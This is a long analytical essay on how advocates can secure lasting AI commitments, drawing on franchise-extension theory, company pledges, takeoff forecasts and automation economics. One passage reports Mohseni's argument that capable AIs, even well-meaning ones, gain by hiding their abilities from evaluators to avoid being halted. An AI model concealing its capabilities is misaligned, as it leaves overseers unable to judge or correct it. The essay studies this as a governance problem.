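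Their model has a poor majority and a rich elite that starts with all the political power. Each year there is a probability q that the poor could revolt successfully, and otherwise a revolt would be hopeless. When a revolt could succeed, the elite can tax itself and pay the poor while keeping power, or it can extend the vote, after which the poor set the taxes every year. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the poor with the rest.

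Suppose four fifths of the people are poor and earn 5 a year, while the rich earn 30, so that the average is 10. The state can tax at most 40 percent of income, because above that people would move their work out of its reach, and it divides the revenue equally. At the highest tax, a poor person keeps 3 and receives 4 from the state, for a total of 7. A revolution would destroy almost half the wealth and leave each poor person 6.5 a year for good. The poor therefore prefer the vote to a revolution, and a revolution to things as they are.

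Now the elite offers money instead, enough to match what the vote would bring. The poor know that it will raise their income to 7 only in years when they are dangerous. If they value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the offer is worth a steady income of 5.2 + 1.8q, where q is the chance that they are dangerous in a given year. When danger comes in one year out of ten, that is about 5.4, and they revolt unless they get the vote. When it comes in nine years out of ten, the offer is worth 6.8 and they accept it. The elite then keeps power, because the poor will probably be dangerous again next year and can expect another payment.

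The turning point in this example is about 0.72, but it is not as sharp as it looks. If the poor expect to win the vote at the next crisis, they may accept one more payment in this one, so an elite facing moderately frequent unrest may be able to put off reform for a while. If unrest comes only one year in ten, waiting is worth only about 6.1 even then, and the poor revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the proposition that sets this threshold, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in *The Journal of Politics*, responded to the correction. The basic reasoning about temporary threats does not depend on the exact threshold.

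Advocates who expect to lose their leverage resemble the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when they can rarely threaten revolt. Payments and consultations will probably stop when the leverage goes, so these advocates should ask for a share of control. Workers who expect to be able to strike effectively every few years have less need for such a share. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, puts the commitment problem at the center of their account of why harmful institutions survive.

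Whether the lesson carries over depends mostly on the model's assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that coups happen, but think that once people have the vote and have formed parties, excluding them becomes relatively hard. Their own history includes a counterexample in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850 the government took the vote from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon staged a coup.

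Nineteenth-century voters also remained useful after they got the vote. Factories needed their labor and armies needed them as soldiers, so an elite that cancelled elections risked the same unrest again. A seat on a body that supervises AI may have no such backing if those who control the AI no longer need the people who sit on it. The power that comes with the seat has to last without the leverage that won it. The history of the franchise offers little evidence on whether it can, because voters never entirely lost their old leverage.

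### Tests of the franchise theory

Acemoglu and Robinson support their account with the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Britain had riots in 1811–1816, 1816, 1819 and 1830 before the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Hyde Park riots of 1866 came a year before the act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. Germany had Europe's largest socialist party, and its poor got a welfare state long before they got real control of the government, as the model predicts where the threat of revolution is constant.

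Acemoglu and Robinson also consider other explanations for why elites extended the vote. If Enlightenment ideas had persuaded them, Sweden and Germany should not have taken so much longer than Britain and France, since the same ideas were available in all four countries. Competition for votes also seems a weak explanation in Britain, where the Conservatives passed the 1867 act and lost the 1868 election. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changing values probably explain why women got the vote, and that the American record is more mixed. Their evidence is suggestive, but it is not a strong test of the theory because it covers only four countries, which they chose themselves.

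A more careful test, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), compares places within one country. It studies the Swing riots, a wave of unrest that happened to fall between the British elections of 1830 and 1831. For each of 244 English constituencies, Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres and compared that count with the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so the study measures how a privileged group reacted to violence by people who could not. Voters who had experienced the riots at first hand were more likely to elect reformers. This supports the claim that fear produced reform, but it cannot show that voters chose reform because they thought promises of money would not be believed.

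The same two economists, Aidt and Franck, later studied members of Parliament and found that the threat of violence mattered less there. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* analyzes the House of Commons vote on the reform bill of 22 March 1831, testing public opinion, political advantage and fear of revolution against one another. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some members also backed the bill out of self-interest, especially those from counties that stood to gain seats. Violent unrest had some influence in towns and none in the countryside. This is fairly encouraging for advocates, since petitions and meetings are much easier to organize than riots and less likely to provoke a crackdown.

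Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution have systematically led to reforms meant to prevent it. Their evidence covers nineteenth-century Europe and Africa as well as the 1832 act.

In the 1860s, after freeing the serfs, the tsar's government set up local assemblies in Russia and gave peasants a share of the seats that varied by district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), by Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger, compares those shares with the frequency of peasant unrest in the preceding years. Because records of unrest are unreliable, and unrest and representation may share hidden causes, the paper uses two older features of each district, the extent of serfdom and the degree of religious division, to predict how much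 unrest it had. Districts with more frequent unrest got less peasant representation, which at first seems to contradict the idea that unrest wins concessions.

The franchise model predicts this when q is high. Peasants who rose up often could expect concessions to continue, so the government had less need to bind itself by giving them seats. The Swing riots were a brief wave, closer to the rare threat that makes an elite share power. On this reading the British and Russian results agree. But the patterns of later spending and taxes in the Russian study do not fit the idea that seats served as a commitment to future redistribution. A simpler explanation is that officials gave the most rebellious peasants the fewest seats because they feared what those peasants would do with them.

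The evidence that threats can produce political reform is reasonably good. The evidence that elites gave away power because nobody would believe their promises of money is much weaker, and the study that most directly examines what people did with the power they gained counts against that explanation. For advocates, this suggests that a short, visible burst of pressure may achieve more than constant unrest. They have less reason to assume that winning a seat will have the effects the theory predicts.

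### Stopping AI while people still can

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to AI itself. In his two-period model, people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period, which permanently preserves the current arrangement. If they let the transition continue, they bargain with the AI again after it has gained capability, independence and bargaining power.

People will halt AI development whenever the later bargain would leave them with less than they have now. Suppose they now get 30 out of 100. If development continues, there will be 1,000 to divide, but whoever controls the AI will be strong enough to leave them only 20. So they halt, and the controller gets 70. Both sides would do better if development continued and people got 100 and the controller 900. But people can't trust the controller to keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it.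 Mohseni proves that if the stronger side can commit in the first period to what it will share in the second, people halt only when no agreement would be better for both sides than halting.

This gives a holder that wants to keep building a selfish reason to accept binding terms. Fearon similarly argues that a rising state may want to limit its new strength, or transfer part of it, because that can keep others from attacking it. In the nineteenth century, great powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

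Trust could replace a binding promise. If the stronger side cares enough about people, people can let the transition go ahead because they expect to do well anyway. But care that falls short of that level can make things worse. In Mohseni's computed example, a wasteful halt occurs in most of the possible second periods when the stronger side does not care at all, and in even more when it cares moderately. A moderately caring side gives people a better deal today, so they have more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts disappear only when the stronger side's care is nearly perfect.

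The argument depends on somebody who can halt development and knows when to do it. In practice that means governments, which may disagree with one another or with the public, and which would need to know how capable the AI has become. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI does better by hiding its ability, as long as hiding takes little effort and evaluators seldom detect it. This includes AIs that mean well, since they also want to avoid being halted. If the same logic applies to companies, a rule that halts development at a certain level of capability gives them a reason to understate their progress. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision on capability alone.

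He also concludes that timing matters, because any device that binds the stronger side comes from a bargain, and a later bargain reflects a later balance of power. Even a good device must hold against a party that may one day outthink whoever enforces it. If the enforcer is another AI system, people depend on how that system treats them, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

### What has happened to the promises of AI companies

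AI companies have already changed some of the promises they made to limit their freedom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy effective 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

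Anthropic still depended on customers, investors and staff when it abandoned its promise. The promise had become harder to keep as rivals pressed ahead, and the company could drop it by revising its own document. This differs from the commitment problem in bargaining theory, in which a party abandons terms once it is strong enough that it no longer needs to offer them. For advocates, competitive pressure may be the more urgent danger, since it can undo promises before AI makes people dispensable.

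OpenAI's cap on profits was more solid, because the company built it into its ownership structure. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), it announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. This could give some reassurance to people worried about one firm owning the gains from AGI. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), the company said it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

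The change went through in October 2025, but outsiders had some influence over it. OpenAI had earlier proposed that the nonprofit give up control. It dropped that part after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities. Investors escaped the cap, but in return the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26 percent of the company. The officials could get these terms because they had the power to block the change, and advocates without that power would probably have got less.

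Two more promises date from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and ANI reported that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could support a commitment by noticing a broken promise while other people still have time to respond, but they would have no vote on what the company does.

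On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could therefore withdraw without breaking any law.

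All of these promises concern safety or money. Companies have mostly offered consultations on who chooses the values of AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to deliberate about AI behavior. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. These experiments show that large groups can produce usable rules for an AI system. But the companies organized them, chose the questions and remained free to ignore the answers. As of early October 2026, none of these promises or consultations amounts to a value-deliberation commitment.

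The record is short, and in each case the company's leaders could give good-faith reasons. Still, it suggests that a promise is more likely to survive if the company needs outside officials' agreement to change it. A company changed the promise it could change alone, but where officials had to agree, it had to give something up to get most of what it wanted.

### What it takes to undo a commitment

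Commitments can be ranked by who has to agree before a holder is free of them.

| Form | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The holder alone | A new statement, and some embarrassment |
| Corporate charter | Directors and shareholders, sometimes with a regulator | A vote, and sometimes negotiation with officials |
| Contract | The holder, if it pays, or both parties together | Damages, or the other party's consent |
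| Statute | A legislature | A majority for repeal, or officials who stop enforcing it |
| Shared control | The holder and whoever shares control | The partner's consent, a way around the partner, or force |

A **public statement** binds a holder only as much as breaking it would hurt. Fearon shows that if a leader risks nothing by making an announcement, the other side will act as though nobody had made it. Leaders make their announcements believable by arranging to suffer if they prove false, for instance by staking their standing with the public at home. A company can do something similar by making a specific promise with a date attached, so that journalists and employees can tell whether the company has kept it. It can break a vague promise to consult humanity with almost no penalty, because nobody can say when it has done so.

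A corporate charter adds people who must agree before a promise can be changed. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. But the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the protection depends on shareholders choosing not to do so. Enforcement also depends on who can sue. Where a charity owns the company, an attorney general usually can, but members of the public usually cannot.

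A contract gives the other party a right to go to court, but courts often award money instead of ordering the company to do what it promised. A company that expects to decide the long-term future of AI would gladly pay large damages for the freedom to decide alone. Advocates would need to be parties to a contract that lets a court block the breach itself.

A statute can take effect and stay in force without the consent of whoever controls the AI. To get it repealed, a company has to persuade a majority of lawmakers in public, where opponents can see the attempt coming. Statutes are harder to rely on when the government itself controls the AI, or when lawmakers depend on the company for tax revenue or military power. They also need officials who will enforce them.

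**Shared control** comes closest to the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because it gives the other party power it can use, not only a claim. Two organizations might each hold part of the credentials needed to change an AI's goals, so that neither could change them alone. Or a foreign government might supply chips that the system needs every year, and stop if the holder cancelled the promised assembly. The holder would need the partner's consent or a substitute for the partner to undo such an arrangement. But the partner can misuse its position, and might prefer a private deal with the holder to a process that includes everyone.

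The ranking describes how hard these commitments are to undo today. Contracts and statutes depend on courts and police that can act against the holder, so they weaken together if that ability declines. Shared control lasts only as long as the holder needs the partner's contribution. If the holder learns to make its own chips, the foreign government's veto disappears without anyone breaking a promise. Shared credentials last longer, provided the holder can't build a second system that doesn't need them. Combining several forms is therefore safer than relying on one, especially if they would fail for different reasons.

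Stronger commitments also require the holder to give up more, so advocates lose the chance to win them sooner. This may be one reason why statements make up so much of the record so far. An advocate who accepts a statement now and hopes to turn it into shared control later will be asking for a larger concession with less leverage. Advocates can also err in the other direction. A commitment that the holder cannot undo is hard for anyone to correct, so advocates would need to build in a way to review it.

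## How the speed of AI progress sets the time available

Advocates who want more than a public statement need time to win it, and takeoff speed limits how much time they get. Leverage depends on three things: how quickly the best AI systems improve, including those a company has not released; how quickly AI's actual share of the economy's work grows; and how long legislatures, courts, unions and treaty negotiators take to decide something and put it into effect. People usually judge takeoff speed by the first of these.

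AI's capabilities and its effects on employment can change at very different speeds, because firms have to test a new system, learn to trust it and reorganize their work before it replaces anyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to add 1.4 percent to productivity over the next three.

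In Mohseni's terms, the holder's independence, θ, depends mostly on deployment, because a company still needs people to repair power lines until machines can do it. More capable AI may raise the holder's bargaining power sooner by helping the holder plan, persuade and hold out. People could then lose much of their share of the gains while most of them still have jobs.

### When AI speeds up AI research

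AI research is mostly done on computers, so AI can help with it before it can help with most other work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research, the research produces better systems, and those systems do still more of it. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on software because a company can use a better system almost immediately but has to wait years for factories to make better chips. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

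Adding researchers doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of computing, stands at 100 and rises by 20 a year. When it reaches 200, with the same staff and chips, it has to rise by more than 40 a year for its growth rate to increase. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from farming to semiconductors, gains have fallen well short of that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached the same conclusion about software in a 2025 study for Forethought, a research group, leaving out any extra help from AI.

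With that help, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15 percent.

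To see whether the loop sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's help to engineers was hard to detect. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, too little for the loop to sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is rising.

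Their result depends heavily on the return to research. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent a point would exceed. But if engineers are only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 percent a point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of the return. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

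Once AI does all the research, people's productivity no longer matters. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for r, the return to research, in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. If r were 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, progress would continue at its existing speed. Both estimates come from limited historical data.

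Other obstacles could slow AI progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and nobody knows whether these must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the little data available that, if they must, software progress alone could not cause an explosion. Training a new system can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are, and AI may run short of data in fields like biology, where physical experiments are slow.

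Acceleration can also begin and then stall. If training involves two steps that each use half the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for the first but cannot improve the second, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy. Those who control advanced AI might then have superhuman AI programmers while still depending on human electricians and truck drivers.

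People outside the companies can slow the loop too, since it will probably need more data centres. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Residents who can block a site therefore have some leverage now, even if they have no skills an AI company needs.

### What companies and forecasters reported in 2026

Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 percent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much work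 AI does, which can rise much faster than the pace of discovery. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders would most need to check that analysis, because a company can work at twice its old speed without the feedback loop sustaining itself.

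Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates have changed several times. Its scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, although most of the team expected it later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, all the contributors to the November update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

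By their definition, AI becomes a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A strike by researchers would then no longer stop the company's work, but it might still slow it, because the definition allows for people still contributing something. Researchers would therefore lose much of their leverage, but not necessarily all of it, and workers elsewhere could keep theirs for longer.

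Other forecasters disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, found that experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a far more demanding milestone than automated AI research, and it came before METR's report. But the definitions probably don't explain a gap of more than twenty years. Much of it comes from disagreement about whether progress in AI research will spread to other work.

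### What can change while a law takes effect

METR measures AI capability partly by time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while AI Futures Project's April update used a doubling time of four to four and a half months. Suppose the best system can now handle a task of one working day, and a new law will take effect in 24 months.

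| Task length doubles every | Growth in 24 months | Task length when the law takes effect | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 times | About 13 working weeks | 1,024 times |
| 7 months | 11 times | About 2 working weeks | 52 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 4 working days | 10 times |

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. The first of those dates is 40 months after the act entered into force and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it.

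The act is a slow and unusually complicated law, and governments can move faster in an emergency. Task length is also a poor measure of leverage. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Still, the table shows why legislators who wait until a capability appears may be regulating a much stronger system by the time their rules apply.

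Passing rules in advance that take effect when AI reaches a certain point could save time. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures early and activating them as evidence comes in. One option they list would let companies continue only if they meet certain requirements, which could include wider public input or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Advocates could use the same approach to secure public deliberation about an AI's values. For example, a law passed now might require a company to convene a citizens' assembly once AI does half of the company's research. But the law would work only if somebody outside the company knew when that had happened.

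### Holders see the deadline first

Companies use their newest systems before they sell them. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed to an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI each day. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, staff saw its effect on research weeks before the public could use it.

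According to thezvi, METR's work on Anthropic shows a clear acceleration only when unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or don't say which measurements companies must report.

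This puts advocates at a disadvantage even if the company never lies. Suppose a company expects to depend on its engineers for one more year, while their union expects five. The union asks for talks on the company's AI values to begin in eighteen months, and the company readily agrees. If the company's forecast is right, a strike would hardly matter by the time the talks open. If the union had known the forecast, it would have asked for talks at once.

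Advocates can therefore bargain for information as well as commitments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would improve estimates of whether the loop sustains itself, and the third would show how much a company still needs its researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require such reports and place independent auditors inside companies.

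*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time. OpenAI urged other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Perplexity would be easy to compare across companies, but it would miss gains from later stages of training, and a company could automate its research rapidly while its perplexity hardly changed.

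### Buying more time, and what it costs

Amodei has proposed that companies slow down together. If this stretched the doubling time from four months to eight, a law that takes 24 months would arrive when AI systems could handle tasks 8 times as long as today's, instead of 64 times as long. The companies could still speed up again whenever they chose.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, is a much more ambitious proposal, written as a detailed scenario and presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Readers who discussed the scenario online suggested alternatives, including tight limits on computing power. One thought these limits might give 15 to 30 more years, even with no attempt to stop research into better algorithms.

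One commenter objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. He wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research as they restrict nuclear secrets. Another participant replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. A third pointed out that if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, each could run it without telling the other. Advocates should worry about that secrecy too, because a treaty would make the two governments the most important AI holders, and people will find it hard to bargain over the values of a system they cannot see being built.

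Ten more years without superintelligence would also not give workers ten more years of leverage. AI continues to progress during the delay in Plan A, and AI well short of superintelligence might do most paid work. Workers could then lose their power to strike long before 2040, even though AI's capabilities had grown more slowly and voters and legislators had gained time to act. To protect workers' leverage, governments would have to slow the spread of AI through the economy, and people would have to give up some of the wealth and medicine it could bring.

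Delay can cost lives as well as wealth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it now would kill everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

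(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today, not those who might live later if humanity survives.

Delaying the launch of superintelligence makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress. If safety progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting usually helps little. Giving less weight to years far in the future lengthens the best delay, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

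Bostrom's figures assume that everyone gets the benefits. If a holder of superintelligence shared only enough medicine to give outsiders 60 more years of life instead of 40, launching now would lengthen their lives on average only if the risk of it killing them were below 33 percent. If the holder shared none, outsiders would bear the risk of an early launch and gain nothing from it. Medicine is usually cheap to copy once discovered, so even a holder who cared only a little about other people might share it. Still, people who have no say over how superintelligence is used have more reason to wait than Bostrom's 97 percent figure suggests.

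The timing of Bostrom's pause would also affect people's leverage. The holders would already have a system they knew to be extremely capable, and perhaps a strong advantage in negotiations. But most of the economy would still depend on human work, because the holders would not yet have deployed the system widely.

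## Gradual and sudden automation of work

A company that has built an extremely capable AI system still depends on people until machines do their work. In Mohseni's model that dependence is 1 − θ, the share of its output the company would lose if everyone else stopped cooperating. If the share is 80 percent today, gradual automation might lower it to 70 percent next year, 60 percent the year after, and so on. Under sudden automation it might stay at 80 percent for six years and fall to 10 percent in the seventh, when a new generation of systems takes over most of the work people still do.

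The number of jobs is a poor guide to whether workers are losing their leverage gradually or suddenly. Suppose a data centre needs ten kinds of work and stops if any one of them is missing, and AI takes over one kind each year. After nine years most of the jobs have gone, but the people who do the tenth kind of work can still shut the place down until AI takes over their work the following year. The workforce as a whole loses its leverage in a single step, even though the jobs disappear gradually. Most individual workers lose theirs sooner, when their own jobs go. If they could learn the tenth job, they would compete for it and weaken the leverage of the people still doing it.

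### What people lose along with their jobs

Work gives people more than the power to strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it also keeps large institutions roughly in line with what people want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests reasonably well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
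2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, the unplanned protection disappears and the deliberate kind weakens too. People with little income have little influence as consumers, and a government that no longer lives on their taxes has less reason to care how they vote.
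4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich on AI can pay for political influence, and friendly laws then make them richer.
5. If all these systems drift, people could permanently lose the ability to shape their future, even though no AI ever seized power and nobody planned the result.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which assumes that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need and that people will not prevent this. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback in such accounts only ever makes things worse, with people hardly reacting as they lose influence. But nineteenth-century English workers broke power looms and threshing machines, and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organize, because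 many are highly skilled professionals.

In Mohseni's terms, resistance raises γ, the holder's cost of conflict, which could make up for some of the dependence that automation removes. But Jedlička notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. He also expects AI to create a bloc of people who would defend it because their livelihoods depend on its growth. His examples are good evidence that people will resist, but only weak evidence that they will succeed.

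Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Competition pushes companies to replace staff with AI, beginning with a freeze on hiring junior office workers and moving up through management. Money also becomes more useful relative to talent. An investor today has to find a brilliant engineer and persuade her to join, but with advanced AI he could run a thousand copies of an AI engineer without persuading anyone. Once governments and companies earn their income from AI, they gain little by spending on schools, wages or welfare and have a reason to cut them.

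Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find that companies might automate so much that they ruin their own customers, even if they all saw the damage coming. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm 70 and costs its industry 35, because the worker spends less. In an industry of ten equal firms, each firm bears only 3.5 of the loss it causes, so all ten go ahead. With these figures, firms in a very crowded market automate twice as much as they would if they decided together, and owners lose as well as workers.

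They also conclude that voluntary agreements, a basic income and taxes on capital income would all fail to stop excess automation, because each firm would still do better by automating. They find that a tax on each automated task would work. The problem shrinks if laid-off workers quickly find other income, and it does not arise for a monopolist. For advocates, the result suggests that some company owners might support a tax they would never take on alone, and that a single company's promise to keep its staff would not last long in a competitive market.

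### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler whose income comes from oil needs enough people to get the oil to a port, but he does not need educated, prosperous taxpayers.

They also quote two political scientists, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea complicates the argument. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers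 spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

That explanation fits the bargaining account well, since the Omanis had leverage without being economically necessary. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can go back to repression when the danger passes, which is the commitment problem again, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could end the danger for good. Oman's success was also limited in a way that matters to advocates, because the sultan provided hospitals but kept control of the government.

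Norway is the more useful example for people who want a say. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and its elections and courts have stayed strong. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income has similar effects, institutions that exist before the money arrives have a much better chance than those people try to build afterwards, which is a reason to ask for commitments early.

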